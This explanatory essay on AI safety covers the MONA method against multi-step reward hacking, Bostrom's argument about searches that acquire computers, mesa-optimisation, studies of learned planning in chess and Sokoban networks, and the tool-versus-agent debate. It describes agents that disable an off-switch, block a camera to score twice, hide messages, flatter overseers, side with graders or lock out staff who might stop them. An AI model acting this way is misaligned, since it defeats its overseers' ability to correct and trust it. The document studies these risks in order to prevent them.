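The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The overseer may be a person or another model, and can take as long as necessary, but must not base the estimate on what happened after the action.

Suppose an overseer gives the delivery robot 6 points of approval for fetching a spare trailer and none for disabling the switch. In the first hour, fetching the trailer earns 6 points in total, making a delivery earns 1, and disabling the switch earns 0, so the robot learns to fetch the trailer. If no trailer were available, ordinary training over eight hours would favour disabling the switch, because that leads to 7 deliveries instead of 4.5. MONA never counts those extra deliveries in favour of the action that made them possible.

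In the programming task, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward than ordinarily trained models, but they wrote much better programs according to the separate tests. MONA also prevented the hidden messages about nationality. In a third experiment, a simple simulated agent could block a camera and so score twice when its designers wanted it to score once. The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. The method worked in these settings without anyone needing to detect the bad strategy.

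Policies were better when the overseer's approval reflected better foresight, and even noisy foresight could work well. But the unwanted strategies could return when approval depended on outcomes. For example, an overseer who waited until evening and then praised whichever morning actions had led to the most deliveries would reward disabling the switch.

According to Farquhar and colleagues' analysis of control incentives, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not any later ones. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. For instance, MONA doesn't prevent flattery, because a single flattering answer can earn approval immediately. A very long or powerful single step may also be hard for the overseer to judge.

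The main drawback of MONA is that the model does not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They do not recommend it for today's systems, because they consider the present danger too limited to justify the possible loss in performance.

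MONA removes an incentive during training, but it doesn't limit what the finished model can do. A model may have learned a tendency to plan ahead from other training. Engineers can also put a MONA-trained model inside a larger planner, as they can with Bengio and colleagues' Predictor. If that planner returns the eight-hour plan with the most expected deliveries, its objective again rewards disabling the switch.

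## Whether a more powerful search becomes an agent without being built as one

In the delivery example, a designer decided which plans the solver could consider and what its objective counted. Step 4 of the argument claims more broadly that a system built around a search procedure is not dangerous as an agent "however strong the search". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a reason to think the strength of the search could matter. He suggests that sufficiently sophisticated software may start to plan its own search, and that its plans may involve the world outside the computer.

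### From planning a search to acquiring computers

Joar Skalse quotes the relevant passage in *Two senses of "optimizer"*. Bostrom's argument runs as follows:

1. A user asks the software for a solution that meets some criterion.
2. The software plans its own search. It decides where to look first, which methods to use, what data to gather and how to use its computers.
3. It judges these plans by an internal criterion, such as a high probability of finding a solution in the time allowed.
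4. It may then find a plan that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt the work.

Skalse objected that this argument moves from solving a problem to steering the environment without justifying the step. He did not dispute that powerful software would manage its own computation well. But a program can run an optimisation algorithm without selecting outputs for their effects on the environment, and he knew of no good argument that more power would change this.

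The jump happens when the passage moves from making the best use of available computers to acquiring new ones. Suppose a program has an hour to find the shortest tour of a list of cities, and a manager program chooses how it will search:

| Plan for the search | Chance of finding the shortest tour in time |
|---|---|
| Start from random tours | 0.50 |
| Start from tours that always visit the nearest city next | 0.60 |
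| Rent ten more computers | 0.85 |
| Rent the computers and lock out staff who might stop the job | 0.90 |

A manager that can choose only the starting tours compares the first two rows and returns the second, and it would do the same if it were a million times faster. The last row can win only if the candidates include actions outside the program and the score depends on what those actions would really do, which is the premise missing from Bostrom's argument.

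Real effects can influence a score even without a world model. A manager might run each search method for a minute and measure its progress, much as the search for an oscillator tested circuits in a laboratory and found a radio. But the manager could discover that renting a computer helps only by trying a method that rents one, and random changes to a search method are unlikely to produce an online purchase.

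One participant in the discussion of Skalse's post pointed out that evaluating a candidate can itself start an agent. A solver that searches over computer programs, as AlphaEvolve does, runs each program to score it. If a candidate program sends emails, the emails go out before the solver has returned anything for a person to approve. Unless engineers isolate the programs being tested, the solver carries out their actions itself.

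Another participant noted that a highly intelligent system may contain a search algorithm with no access to the system's world model. A third answered that the algorithm could use its hardware as makeshift sensors and build a world model of its own. This is possible in principle, but it assumes that the algorithm searches a set of programs rich enough to include one that does this.

A stronger search alone therefore doesn't supply the missing premise. But renting computers is an ordinary way to finish a calculation on time, so people have a reason to let a manager do it.

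### How training can change a solver

A reply to Skalse's post accepts that a solver left alone generally won't turn itself into a system that steers its surroundings, but argues that a training procedure can make the change from outside. The program that adjusts a network's numbers doesn't depend on any action by the network, and it may favour a network that steers if steering earns a better training score. The reply predicts that many networks will be solvers early in training and will steer their surroundings later.

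Hubinger and colleagues coined the term mesa-optimisation for a related possibility. The training algorithm, which they call the base optimiser, searches for a network that scores well on a base objective. If the network it finds runs a search of its own, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective of its search is the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective.

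In one of their examples, developers reward a system for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The system might learn to search for doors or for red things. Either goal earns full reward until the system enters a maze with blue doors and a red object elsewhere. As the reply to Skalse observes, even a solver can fail this way, because every search procedure has an objective and training may have given it the wrong one.

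Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers to be most useful in varied environments. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. Let P be the bits that training can supply and N the number of situations that each need a different policy. If the trained network supplies x bits itself whenever it runs, and producing such a network uses up f(x) bits of training, then each situation receives

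(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits of optimization, and it takes 10 of them to give the network one bit of its own search. With five situations, a network that does no search gets 200 bits of tuning for each, while a network that relies entirely on its own search gets 100 bits in each. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 100. The network's own search does better when there are many situations because training has to divide its effort among all of them, whereas the network can concentrate on the one it is in. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

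They also suggest that predicting people may encourage mesa-optimisation, because people search for ways to reach their goals and a good predictor may have to reproduce some of that search. Branwen first thought the danger from a tool's internal planning was mostly theoretical. He took it more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, imitated agents.

### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

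In 2019 the case for mesa-optimisation rested mainly on such arguments. Researchers have since found internal planning in networks that play games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the neural network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the hand-written tree search that normally accompanies it. The network alone receives a position and proposes a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

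The experiment used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on information about the third.

In the first experiment, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into the original. Copying the layer 10 activity for the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the square they had altered and the square where the first move would land, the largest drop from any one square in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

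A second experiment zeroed a single number that controls how much information flows from the third move's square to the first move's square, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. This reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple statistical model also predicted the third move's destination from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

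These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, which a search would have to do. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that the network considers multiple branches and looks ahead as far as the seventh move, which appears to be near its limit.

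Finding a search inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network favoured after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but later layers replaced sharp moves, often sacrifices, with quieter ones. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Hubinger and colleagues had written that the mesa-objective determines which objective a mesa-optimiser appears to pursue, but in this network learned habits can override the search.

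Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, provides a clearer case of planning. Pushing a box into a corner can make a level impossible, so the player has to think ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network built without a separate world model or planning program. They found internal signals for each square that indicated where the network would walk and which way it would push boxes. The signals formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route was blocked, the network often replaced it.

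To test whether these plans guide the network's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the signals to favour the long one. The network took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% after edits of similar size in random directions. When the edited plan concerned a box, the rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how such a network plans. Some of the network's learned numbers encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a world model.

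*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same kind of network, found a small, harmless version of what Bostrom describes. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Each step gives it more time to compute, and training encourages the habit. The network thus acts on its surroundings to help its own search. Both conditions of the missing premise hold here, because the candidates include walking and the training score depends on whether the network solves the level.

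None of this quite confirms the prediction, made in the reply to Skalse, that solvers will start to steer. The Sokoban networks were trained to act in a game from the start and learned to plan in order to act well, so training added search to an agent. The nearest evidence of a change in the predicted direction comes from the training run of OpenAI's o3, in which a model that returns text became more inclined to side with its grader. This shows a change in the goal the model's answers serve, but not that the model searches internally.

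### Whether training favours search

Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people should expect training to produce models that search, because search is a relatively simple procedure that works well in new situations. Ivan Vendrov disputed this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), arguing that a short program often takes a lot of computation to run. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items.

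Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check. Deep learning instead fixes the number of steps and the amount of memory a network can use, then looks for the weights that give the best results within those limits. Evaluating many candidates takes computation that the network could have used to apply good rules of thumb. Vendrov therefore expected training to produce something closer to a collection of such rules than a search.

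He acknowledged that his argument does not apply to controllers such as thermostats, which can pursue a target without comparing candidates. It is also weaker in settings such as randomised mazes, where few shortcuts exist and a network may have to search.

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) replied that good searches rarely work by listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone who needs groceries first looks for a gap in their calendar, because time is scarce and shops are plentiful, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. A problem-solver can find shortcuts like this by temporarily ignoring some of a problem's constraints, and this method works for many different goals. Vendrov said the reply moved him substantially towards expecting trained networks to contain efficient searches, though he still rejected the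 argument from short programs.

The game-playing networks fit both positions. Sokoban offers few shortcuts, so it resembles the settings that Vendrov made an exception for. Leela's network was trained to match the preferences of a tree search, using games in which that search had chosen the moves. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a hand-written search might reduce the need for a learned one, but in this case the hand-written search provided a training target that looking ahead helps the network match. Jenner and colleagues caution that no immediate conclusions about language models can be drawn from their results.

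*Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* accepts that some setting of a language model's weights could in principle make it pursue a goal, but finds no reason why training on prediction alone would produce such weights. It tentatively concludes that the danger comes from systems that people build to take actions. If that is right, the main question is why people build them.

### Systems that choose their own data and computations

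*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that an AI limited to giving information will be less intelligent than one that can act. Branwen begins with what he calls a trivial proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act and only report its answers. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead for the benefits of its experiments to outweigh the losses.

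His more substantial point is that choosing what to learn from can save a lot of work. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug out of 1,000 possible doses and already knows that the highest one works. Each test shows whether one dose is enough. The laboratory needs 999 tests to be certain of the answer if it has to fix them all in advance, but only ten if it can choose each test after seeing the last result, because it can start in the middle and halve the range every time.

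Branwen finds the same advantage at many levels of AI. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute. A training program can choose its next examples, and a design program can choose the network's structure. He concludes that every sufficiently hard problem becomes a problem of learning which actions to take.

This counts very different things as actions. A network that concentrates on part of a photograph changes only its own computation. A program that chooses among stored examples is selecting in Demski's sense, since it can go back and choose others. Neither steers anything outside the computer. The dose-finding program does affect patients if its tests involve them, and a program rewarded for fast progress might choose tests that put them at risk.

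The argument therefore shows that good solvers benefit from making choices, but many of those choices need not affect anything outside the machine. Karnofsky answered that a tool can report which data it needs and leave people to collect them. That works for ten tests over several weeks but becomes impractical when a program needs thousands of results an hour and each result determines the next question.

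### Why people turn tools into agents

Branwen's other argument is economic. He writes that people don't want good advice from Google Maps, they want to reach their destination "without doing any driving". He also points out that a human reviewer limits how fast a system can work. If people account for half of the delay in an automated trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

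A much faster solver is no more of an agent than a slower one, but its owner has far more reason to connect it directly to an executor, with no person checking its plans. Suppose a solver takes an hour to produce a plan and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Removing the person cuts the total from 70 minutes to 60, a saving of 14%. If a faster solver takes one minute, removing the person cuts the total from 11 minutes to 1, a saving of 91%.

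Reviewers may also become less useful as the software improves. Branwen describes chess contests in which people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because a human opponent made an error, such as a slip of the mouse, that their program could exploit. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. However, a chess program's errors are easy to count, and people may value a reviewer much longer in work where a single mistake does serious harm.

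Drexler argues that general intelligence does not have to take the form of an agent. He describes a future in which separate AI systems provide services, such as translating languages or developing new services, much as firms and departments do now. Together, these systems could eventually do any task that people want done, so the collection would be generally intelligent even though no single system in it pursued one overall goal.

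In Drexler's model, agents are one kind of product that AI services can supply. Many specialised AI tools can speed up AI development while people guide the work and monitor it from outside the fastest loops. He argues that even a system made of rational agents need not maximise any single objective, just as an economy doesn't. He also thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to machines.

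Hubinger and colleagues suggest this approach as a possible way to reduce mesa-optimisation, because a network trained on a narrow range of tasks has less need to search. But a collection of bounded services can still contain a loop. If one service plans deliveries, another carries out the plans and a third reports the results, the three together may steer towards a badly chosen target, as the trolley did. Drexler accepts that services could help people build dangerous agents, and he calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

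Branwen and Drexler disagree most directly about what buyers want. Branwen expects them to pay for finished results with no person in between, while Drexler expects bounded services to deliver those results just as well. Neither view requires a search procedure to become an agent on its own.

### The predictions of 2012 and 2016

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI [artificial general intelligence] will work". By 2016 he thought reinforcement learning might make agents much easier to build than tools.

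In 2026 programmers could still separate calculating an action from executing it, since the same language model can either answer a question on a screen or take actions in a loop. AlphaEvolve is also close to being a tool rather than an agent when engineers read its best programs before using them. Its work on scheduling and circuit design resembles the bounded services that Drexler described.

Developers have also built agents, though. The agents in OpenAI's and AISI's tests were general-purpose language models with tools attached, which fits Branwen's forecast better than the idea of many narrow services. These tests don't measure how much of the work people give to AI involves agents, so they can't establish whether agents or non-agent AI tools are more common.

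Karnofsky's 2016 view was right about the importance of reinforcement learning, which developers used to train models that keep working through long tasks. It was less accurate about effective tools, which did not prove much harder to build than effective agents, because developers first train language models to predict text and that stage already produces a system that can answer questions.
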